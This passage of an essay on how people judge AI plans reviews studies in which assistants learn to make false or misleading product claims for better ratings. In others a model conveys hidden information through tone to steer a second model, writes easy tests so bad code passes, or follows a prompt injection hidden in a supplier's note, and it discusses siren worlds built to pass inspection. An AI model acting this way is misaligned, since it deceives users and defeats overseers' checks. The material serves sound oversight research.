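| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate ratings got nearly perfect ratings but gave bad advice. Its customers' average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed. Training on hindsight ratings made the average positive, and the assistant's own, less accurate model worked almost as well as the larger one. The researchers found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and online courses.

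*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined what training on immediate ratings had changed. After the training, the assistant claimed that a product had a feature it lacked in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8%. When the product data did not specify the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that the problem was less confusion about the facts than a failure to report them. True but misleading statements became the most harmful kind, and the utility customers lost to them nearly doubled. A check for false claims would miss these statements, even though they would lead the customer to buy the wrong television.

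Hindsight ratings still left the assistant some reasons to mislead. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two models had, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained assistant told the customer that the $950 model was the only choice. The simulated outcome covered only the dishwasher the customer bought. Its racks did adjust, so the outcome did not show that the customer had spent $180 more than necessary. The researchers also tested a version that gives the rater complete information, which would have included the cheaper model.

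### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, who each took part in one of 10 shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask an assistant about the feature and the price. Participants decided whether to buy the item and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

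| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share who returned the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants almost equally, even though the hindsight-trained one gave much better advice. A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer it. People's first ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase served them when they used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not when they used the one trained on immediate ratings. This suggests that people can predict outcomes reasonably well when the advice is honest.

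The study made the bad outcome very easy to recognize. Participants knew from the start what they needed, and the researchers told them whether they had got it. Nobody had to notice an unexpected flaw or work out what it would lead to. The official would be in the same position if her only requirement were that three villages keep their wells, and someone who knew the future told her they would not.

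The information the buyers received was also true. The human study therefore shows that people revise their ratings when they learn what really happened, but not that they can judge a simulated outcome that may be wrong. People who bought nothing received no further information, so those whom an assistant had dissuaded from buying a good television could not find out. Similarly, if the official rejects a good plan and sees only the consequences of her decision, she may never learn that she was wrong to reject it. A simulator could show her the consequences of both accepting and rejecting the plan.

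### Harm that people don't notice in hindsight

Chatbot companies already collect something like both kinds of rating, because some users rate a conversation before they act on the advice and others rate it afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for those that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against her values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

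Users gave well below average ratings to conversations that showed signs they had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message the AI had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Hindsight seems to have lowered these ratings, but the researchers identified these cases partly by the users' regret, so low ratings are unsurprising.

The cases in which users had adopted false beliefs are more worrying. Some users had ended relationships or lost money because of a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed, and most of them still believed it. Users rated such conversations above average. These users had already lived through some of the consequences but did not see them as the result of a mistake. Hindsight feedback helps only if people can recognize a bad outcome once it has happened.

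A short delay is not enough either. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a company's attempt to train chatbots on predicted thumbs-up ratings. Users often skipped the rating when a chatbot asked a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictions favored long answers over questions. Many ratings also came during the thanks and goodbyes at the end of a conversation, which rewarded flattery. The team stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

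Some consequences take weeks to measure. In a month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt slightly better while talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than while talking to one that avoided it. By the end, the relationship-seeking AI had not improved their mental health or social lives.

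When developers can't wait that long, they can at least record how reliable each rating is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the feedback's reliability to each training example. Once the model is in use, they tell it that a highly reliable monitor is watching. They hope the model will then behave as good feedback would have taught it to, even though much of the feedback it received was poor.

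### When the simulator has to read the plan

A simulator of the official's plan could not be as independent of the AI as the shop simulator. Simulating a purchase requires only the customer's choice of television, but simulating thirty years of canals and water prices requires the plan itself as input, and the AI wrote it. Deleting the plan's arguments and leaving only the canals, wells and prices would not fully solve this, because the AI chose those too.

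Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a simulator that does read the advice. A language model predicts chains of events that might follow from the advice and describes how they would affect different groups, such as small business owners or rural communities. The adviser then revises its answer. On 100 prompts about harms that are not immediately obvious, the method improved results by more than 20%. Sun and colleagues argue that the simulator does not need good values because it only has to predict consequences. But their benchmarks did not test whether the predicted events would really happen, or whether an adviser could learn to write advice that makes the simulator's predictions too optimistic.

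An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that a simulator with no stake in the outcome can still be manipulated by whatever writes the text it reads. For *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the researchers had a language model rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the correct decision in their invented data. In one version, a second model made a decision from the rewritten text, and the first model's reward depended on the result. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the second model's decisions followed the tone. The second model never changed during training, so it had not been trained to cooperate.

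Farquhar and colleagues conclude that overseers should reward each step based on whether it seems like a good idea in advance, not on its results. They mainly worry about strategies that take several steps. In another of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. When it was trained in the usual way, it learned to write tests so easy that bad programs passed them. When the researchers rewarded each step separately, the model no longer gained from making the tests easy, and its programs were better.

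They discuss the RLHS paper and argue that foresight feedback will be safer for future AI systems with superhuman abilities. But they concede that their method does not prevent flattery or a false claim about a television, because each takes only one step. They would rely on other methods for these, such as AI assistance for the overseer.

Hindsight feedback helps when an AI misleads people about where its advice will lead, while foresight feedback helps when an AI produces good-looking results in a way its overseer doesn't understand. The official could require both, approving a plan only if it makes sense to her beforehand and she accepts the simulated result, though this would cause more false alarms.

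### A simulator trained for approval

If developers also rewarded the simulator whenever people rated the outcome it showed them highly, it would learn to predict pleasant outcomes whether or not they were likely. In the television example, $w(s)$ would shift toward the possibility that B has 8K resolution. If that possibility had a weight of 95%, the hindsight value would be 0.90, the same value that the customer's own mistaken belief produced. She would probably also be harder to correct, because she would think she had already seen how the purchase turned out.

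Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt would not prevent this, because the bias would be in the simulator itself. The bias would also make the ratings less informative. If every purchase ended well in the simulation, good and bad advice would get similar ratings, and training could no longer favor the good advice.

Developers could create this problem unintentionally if they use the same model to give advice and simulate its outcomes, and keep updating that model on people's ratings. The updates may change its predictions along with its advice. Lang and colleagues describe a related danger but leave it out of their analysis. An AI that manages someone's savings could assure her that they are growing when they are not.

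The obvious precaution is to use a separate simulator trained only on what really happened, such as which televisions customers returned and why. For a water plan, the authority could test the simulator on old canal projects whose results are known but were left out of its training data. A good record on these tests would be less reassuring if an AI had picked the plan from thousands because its simulated future looked pleasant.

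## Judging AI-proposed plans before they are carried out

The surest way to find out how well people judge plans is to carry the plans out and compare the results with the ratings. This isn't feasible for thirty years of canal building, but it is for research ideas that take a few months to test. In two linked studies, experts rated written ideas from people and from an AI system, other researchers carried some of them out, and new reviewers rated the results. The second ratings are a kind of hindsight feedback, based on real outcomes instead of simulated ones.

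### Rating research ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, first had 49 researchers in natural language processing (computing that deals with human language) each write up an idea. The ideas had to be about *prompting*, the wording of instructions to a language model, for purposes such as reducing social bias or factual errors. Every write-up followed a template that covered the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback in case the experiment failed.

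The AI ideas came from a much wider search than the human ones. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, of which only about 200 were distinct. It compared these in pairs over five rounds and kept the ones that won most often. In a test on conference submissions, the same model had picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time, so the AI ideas had been selected to some extent for what reviewers like. The 49 people submitted one idea each, and 37 of them thought of it on the spot. On average, the 49 considered their idea only slightly better than their typical past idea.

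A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which came from AI and which from people. They spent about half an hour on each review and gave scores from 1 to 10. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up in every analysis Si and colleagues ran. The difference in overall scores, 4.85 for AI ideas and 4.68 for human ideas, was small enough to be due to chance.

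There were already signs that these ratings might not predict much. Overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting the reviewer found the idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible it seemed (0.10). When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether the idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for reviewers of finished papers at a major conference.

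### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five for each project.

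| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, before → after | Change | Human ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas in this sample scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, and their scores fell more on all four after execution. These two results are statistically significant.

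The evidence that the human ideas turned out better is weaker. They scored higher on every measure after execution, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The human lead is statistically significant on everything except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately. However, reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse.

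To choose among several AI plans, the official would need ratings that distinguish the better ones, which the reviewers' ratings hardly did. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards (a correlation of −0.32). Each group was small, so these figures are imprecise, and when reviewers disagree this much, their scores will correlate weakly even if they track quality to some extent. Carlsmith is optimistic about evaluating experimental research because later experiments settle disagreements, but the first reviewers had no experimental results to consult.

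The AI ideas may have fallen further because of how they were selected. A search through 200 ideas for the ones that reviewers would like will tend to find some that read better than they work, while each person had submitted only one idea. But language models may also write such ideas even without a search. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to carry out a random sample of the AI ideas as well as the top-ranked ones.

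### Why the second reviewers were harsher

The scores could also have dropped because the people who carried out the ideas had changed them for the worse. Si and colleagues didn't allow changes to the proposed method and had everyone write down any other change. People made about three changes per project, for AI and human ideas alike, all to details of the experiments. One change was needed because an AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist.

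The most consequential change was to six AI ideas that called for people to evaluate the results. To save time and money, the researchers who carried them out used AI judges instead. A first-round reviewer had liked one of these ideas because native speakers of several languages would rate the output, and a second-round reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas changed the drop in effectiveness only from 1.88 points to 1.92. Reviewers also considered the AI and human projects about equally faithful to the original proposals and gave their code the same average score. The one remaining difference is the time spent, which averaged 94 hours for AI ideas and 113 for human ones.

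The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. In the first round, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One considered an AI idea worth publishing "if the experiments show significant improvements". In the second round, almost every reviewer discussed the actual results. One pointed out that an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, which no one could have learned from the proposal.

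But second-round reviewers also complained about missing comparisons with established methods, unusual ways of measuring success, and heavy computing requirements. First-round reviewers had almost entirely overlooked such problems, even though the proposals included experiment plans and the reviewers knew enough to notice them: 72 of the 79 had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. They could therefore have imagined at least some of these flaws, and a checklist might have helped reviewers notice them.

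A polished text can also hide the fact that nobody has tested the idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared untested rewrites of 26 ideas with the originals, which researchers had carried out. In ten cases, a judge shown only the final text preferred the rewrite. Some of the rewrites may be better, but the judge had no evidence of that.

### Can AI predict which ideas will work?

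*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) is the most direct comparison of people and AI at this task. It describes a system that reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers with known results, and let it look up related work. They tested it on papers published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. In natural language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time and beat 25 human experts by a large margin.

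That is better than chance, but it still means choosing the worse idea more than a third of the time. The pairs also came from published papers, so they probably leave out ideas that failed so badly that nobody wrote them up.

The system's main advantage for oversight is that it learned from results instead of approval. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs from 724 public rankings of AI methods. A water authority would struggle to find thousands of comparable pairs of canal projects for a model to learn from.

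Models without such training can forecast badly. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 advances in eight sciences into questions about the future and put them to six models. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did on advances made after its training data ended.

| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
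|---|---|---|
| Pick which of four approaches will produce the advance | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Propose an approach | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| Say whether a described advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% correct | 57.0% by always answering "no" |

GPT-5.4 was good at recognizing the right approach on a short list but worse at generating one, much like the students with their objectives. But knowing how something might work did not help the model judge whether it would happen. In one case, it predicted that a real finding about opioid painkillers would not appear by the end of 2025, and that a false, altered version would.

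These questions were very specific, and Wu and colleagues report no human forecasts to compare with the models'. GPT-5.4 is also older than the Astra 6.2 model that took the workday test. So the results don't show that people would have done better, or that newer models still have this weakness.

### Flawed plans for everyday tasks

Most people who approve AI plans are not experts, and the plans concern more ordinary matters than research. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Three of its plans were correct and three had flaws.

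The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan before the agent started and whether they could check and correct each step as the agent carried it out. All participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones. These equal rates give a $d'$ of zero, so on this measure they could not tell the two kinds of plan apart.

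That is slightly unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan didn't always lead to a bad result. Working alone, the agent paid the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite a flawed plan, but got the Japan trip right only 6% of the time with a correct one. The currency task is a clearer test. The plan put two required trades in a single step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of the trades every time. The participants had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial, yet about 84% of those who could not edit the plan trusted it.

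The currency plan only needed a step split in two, and participants who could edit had a button for that, but only 10% to 13% of them ended up with a correct result. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so they weren't simply passive. But the flawed plans were clearly laid out and covered most of what the task required, so they looked finished. "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement," one participant wrote. Gaole He and colleagues call such output "convincingly wrong".

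Editing also damaged good plans. On a five-point scale, the average quality of the three correct plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When the agent then worked without further checks, its success at setting an alarm fell from 95% to 75%. The true damage may be slightly greater, because the researchers excluded four people who produced more than three poor plans.

Checking each step helped more, at least on the Japan trip. The agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who could intervene at that point raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, however, the four groups got a similar share right (47% to 56%), and neither kind of involvement made people's trust more accurate. Current agents make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, which makes flawed plans rarer but doesn't make people better at spotting them.

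### From ineffective plans to harmful ones

The failed plans in these studies were mostly ineffective, not harmful. A prompting method that does no better than a simpler one wastes a hundred hours of a researcher's time, and someone who notices a missing currency trade can usually make it later. The reviewers were looking for promising ideas and had no particular reason to check them for harm. They might have read more suspiciously if they had been looking for dangers. Some dangers are also easier to see than a lack of benefit. A researcher has to run an experiment to learn that a prompt doesn't work, but the official can see from a map that a canal runs through a marsh.

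Other weaknesses probably do carry over. Reviewers who assume that a method will work as described may also assume that a safety valve will. Reviewers who overlook a missing comparison in an experiment plan may overlook a missing safeguard in a water plan, since in both cases they have to notice something that isn't there. Selection pressure can favor plans with hidden dangers, just as it can favor plans that don't work.

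The usual way to find out which ideas are overrated is to carry them out, as Si and colleagues did. A research funder can do this because a few good projects make up for many failures. But it doesn't work for a plan that would permanently salt the region's wells, so the official has to recognize the harm beforehand.

### Approving what agents do

Some AI agents ask for permission before they run a command, send a file or spend money, and people's answers are evidence of how well they recognize harmful actions. Users of Claude Code often reject its plans, but they approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

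Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and saw, among other permission requests, one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the checker the default, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. Still, the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

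More attention would not always help, because the approval request may not show the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that experienced developers also tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, although the two may not match.

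Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people were no better at refusing an agent's unrequested actions when they had set their own rules in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these unrequested actions. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions.

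The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the second leaves out actions that a rule had already settled, and because Yan added some people to the rule-writing group without random assignment. Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. But the rule-writers also approved 15 of 31 requests to post publicly that the user was traveling.

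*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell people what an action will lead to. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would break the user's rule.

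The researchers divided 80 people among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones. The last column gives the $d'$ calculated from the approval rates.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.26 |
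| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 |
| The exact action, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.77 |

People with more information approved fewer harmful requests and only slightly fewer harmless ones, so they had become more discerning as well as stricter. The last row is the most relevant to the official, because there a sentence explains the consequence of what is in the log, as "the sea floods coastal towns" does for a chemistry report. However, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The statement also seemed to make no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, since people approved 7 of 30 such requests with or without it.

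A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people checked an agent's answers using a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Compared with the old interface, they found errors faster, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

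The statements of consequences in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues were always accurate. In practice, a monitoring program would have to work out the consequences, and the researchers' own monitor detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. It could look for violations only because the user had already said what the agent must not do. The official can write such a rule about the villages' wells, but not about an outcome that has never occurred to her.

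## Futures selected to look good: siren worlds and indescribable hellworlds

So far the official has judged one plan at a time. Suppose her AI system instead drafts a billion plans, simulates the region each would produce, and shows her the one she is most likely to approve. The system cannot misrepresent the simulation, which she can inspect for as long as she likes. In the thought experiment *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a hard enough search of this kind will find a future that looks wonderful but is terrible.

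### Armstrong's argument

1. A possible future contains far more than anyone can inspect. The judge has only limited *inspection criteria*: her values, the questions she thinks of asking, and her tools for answering them.
2. Some terrible futures therefore meet her criteria very well.
3. A search ranks possible futures by how well they meet the criteria.
4. A thorough search includes the terrible futures that meet them best, and ranks some of these at the top.
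5. The judge approves the top-ranked future. It is the best at passing inspection, which doesn't make it the best to live in.

To support the second step, Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligence that has hidden its malice. Its makers have forced it to present future worlds honestly and to create exactly the one they approve, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show them. It would design a *siren world*, one that people find irresistible and that hides enormous suffering in details too complex for them to examine. The world might look wrong and frightening at first. But as people studied it, they would seem to discover what they had valued all along, and closer inspection would remove every doubt. Yudkowsky felt a mild version of this attraction to the utopia he had designed to offend himself.

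Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the scenario. If such a world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will come across it even if nobody designed it.

A *marketing world* ranks first because everything in it serves to win the judge's approval. It contains no deliberately hidden horror, but it may be terrible as a side effect. For example, the region in the official's simulation might spend its whole repair budget on the fountains and schools that inspectors visit. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one with a population of happy, free people and the other with human-like puppets. If an outside observer scores both populations on a scale known in advance, the second superintelligence can make its puppets do whatever scores highest, so they can outscore people who are really happy but don't spend their days proving it.

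Adding checks rules out some bad worlds but also changes what the search selects for. If the official adds an automated audit, the winning plan will be one that both passes the audit and appeals to her.

In *damiensnyder's shortform*, damiensnyder doubted that a bad world could look better than every good one until reading a comment that suggested finding the image an AI classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat to people. ReQueST rewarded realistic clips to avoid a similar problem.

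### Taking the first acceptable future

Armstrong's remedy is to search less. In a discussion of the essay, he supposed that one possible world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. The table shows what a judge can expect if she picks the best-looking of a given number of random worlds.

| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected | The best-looking world is almost certainly |
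|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{90}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-30}$ | Unacceptable, because the search found nothing good |
| $10^{110}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{-10}$ | Acceptable |
| $10^{130}$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{10}$ | A siren or marketing world |

As one commenter objected, siren and marketing worlds make up the same share of a small search as of a large one. But a judge who picks the best-looking world will choose a single siren world over ten billion acceptable ones, so a larger search is still riskier.

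Another commenter, Lumifer, proposed that the judge look at worlds in random order and take the first acceptable one. With Armstrong's numbers, her chance of picking a siren or marketing world is then about one in $10^{20}$, however many worlds there are. Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own suggestion of ranking a limited number of worlds.

She can still make ordinary mistakes. The better overseer from the first example approves 891 of 990 good plans and one of 10 bad ones, so if she takes the first plan she approves, it has a 1 in 892 chance of being bad. She might well accept that risk for a reservoir, but perhaps not for the future of humanity. The plans also have to reach her in random order. If an AI system decides which plan she sees first, it can search for one that looks good to her before she starts.

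Armstrong also suggested limiting the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to $2^{25}$ futures, or about 34 million, probably too few to include a marketing world by chance. One could still appear if a decision creates an AI with an interest in passing inspection. One commenter imagined that buying shares in a small company leads, years later, to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI will never exist unless the inspector approves its world, so it has a reason to make the world persuasive. If the inspector checks a random spot on Earth, the AI could cover the planet with billboards to persuade the inspector to build it.

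### The arithmetic of selection pressure

The option that looks best in a search usually looks better than it is, even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose ten companies bid for the right to pump from an aquifer that is worth the same to all of them. If each bids its honest estimate, the company that overestimates most will win. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that a company that knew the exact value would win only about once in 512 auctions, because the other nine would all have to guess too low.

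Plans also differ in true value, so the best-looking plan is usually better than average as well as overrated. Let $P$ be how good a plan looks to the official and $G$ how good it is, both measured in standard deviations from the average plan. If both are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, then

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is the part of the plan's value that she cannot see. She chooses by $P$ alone, so $Z$ averages zero for the winner, just as it does for any other plan. For the best-looking of $N$ plans, therefore,

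$$E[G_{\text{winner}}] = \rho \, E[\max P]$$

A perfect judge would gain $E[\max P]$. With a correlation of 0.5, the official gains half as much, whatever the number of plans. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves this result. In the paper's simulation with 4,096 options, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 got 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain.

In the last column of the next table, one plan in 10,000 also has a feature that makes it look ten standard deviations better, regardless of its true value.

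| Plans searched | Gain of a perfect judge | Gain with correlation 0.5 | Same, with rare flukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.80 |

Without flukes, searching more plans always helps, though the winner falls further short of how good it looks. With flukes, the official does worse with 10,000 plans than with 100, because the larger set usually includes a fluke, which wins even though it is no better than average. A test of her general accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, since the flukes lower the correlation only from 0.500 to about 0.498.

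If flukes can be of any size, a longer search finds ever larger ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, strong selection can end with options no better than average. They assume that errors are independent of true value and that extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors. Their result also limits the advice to take the first acceptable option, because under these assumptions, someone who picks at random among all the options above a threshold loses the whole benefit of selection as she raises the threshold.

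This helps settle a dispute among Armstrong's readers. One commenter argued that the top-ranked world should still be the judge's best bet, even if it is overrated, because her criteria are her best estimate of what is good. That is correct if the errors are normally distributed and constant in size, but if they are heavy-tailed, the top-ranked world may be no better than a random one.

Picking the option that looks best can also be worse than picking at random. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that this can happen even with normally distributed errors, if the errors are largest for the worst options. In one simulation, searching eventually did harm even though the judge had a ranking accuracy of 83%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the choice as a competition among the very highest scores, which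 bad options can win despite a lower average score if their scores vary enough.

Suppose that 1% of plans are bad. The official's scores for good plans average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and her scores for bad plans average 0, with a standard deviation of 2. If she approves every plan that scores above 1, 0.6% of the plans she approves are bad. If she raises the threshold to 5, 66% are bad, because good plans almost never score that high. In the signal detection model, where the scores of good and bad plans had the same spread, raising the threshold always made an approved plan less likely to be bad.

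Armstrong gives a reason to expect appearances to vary most among bad worlds. An AI with more control over how people look and behave can make their world appear better. Without such control, a world's appearance depends on what its inhabitants happen to be doing when the judge looks.

### How often selection backfires

Reddy M and Karmakar produced the effect on a small scale with short computer programs. One judge ran each program and counted how many of eight test cases it got right. A second judge had learned to score programs from surface features, such as which instructions they contained. A program picked at random got about 8% of the cases right. The first judge's picks from 2,048 programs got 83% right. The second judge's picks improved as the pool grew to about 512 programs, then got worse, and its picks from 2,048 got only 10% right.

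The same researchers tested whether persuasion or selection does more damage. Instructing a language model to write answers that would win over an AI judge didn't raise the scores. But when they searched through answers written without that instruction, they found some whose scores exceeded their real results by 0.53, where 1 is a perfect result. This supports Armstrong's claim that a search can find deceptive options that nobody designed to deceive. It also fits the finding that research ideas an AI system had picked from thousands of drafts lost more of their appeal than human ideas did once people carried them out.

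Other evidence is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails, although one test was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on sets of 32 answers to questions with known solutions. Choosing the top-scoring answer rarely backfired, and did so only in programming tasks. But 32 answers are too few to reveal a fluke that occurs once in 10,000, and a short answer has much less room for hidden flaws than a thirty-year future.

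### Objections to siren worlds

Good worlds may be far more common than siren worlds, because a siren world needs machinery to conceal its horror and a good world doesn't. Armstrong raises this point himself and accepts that it might protect a judge whose only worry is siren worlds. It doesn't protect her from marketing worlds, which outrank good worlds because all their resources go into looking good.

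A commenter suggested that deceptive worlds might not be rare. People will try to build AI systems that make the world good, but some of these systems will have subtly wrong goals and could create worlds that look excellent but aren't. If such failures are more common than successes, even the first world that passes inspection is probably bad. Armstrong called this an interesting thought and didn't rebut it.

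Another commenter argued that the things people value occur together. A society with little poverty and good education will probably also have few unwanted pregnancies, even if nobody asks for that. An engineer who designs a fast and efficient car will make it aerodynamic without being told to. The commenter accepted that a malevolent AI could build a siren world, but doubted that marketing worlds would arise by themselves.

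Armstrong answered that even if a world can have a lot of two good things, the world with the most of one may have little of the other. The world with the most bananas, for example, probably has no apples. An AI told only to minimize abortions could choose a world where nobody conceives. The car example works because air resistance slows a real car. If the AI only has to convince an inspector that the car is fast, the car's shape matters only if she checks it. The package argument is therefore stronger for a search that measures real results than for one that measures approval.

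The most practical objection is that nobody can simulate whole worlds. One reader didn't see how a siren world could seduce people who can't observe it. Armstrong replied that an early proposal by Christiano did involve searching through such worlds, and that people might someday ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its plan, then approve or reject it after a glance at the result. The official does something similar whenever she reads a description of the region in thirty years. Selection pressure also doesn't require a complete simulation. Training a system on her approvals already selects for what she approves, and a crude description gives her less to inspect than a whole world would.

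### A world too bad to explain

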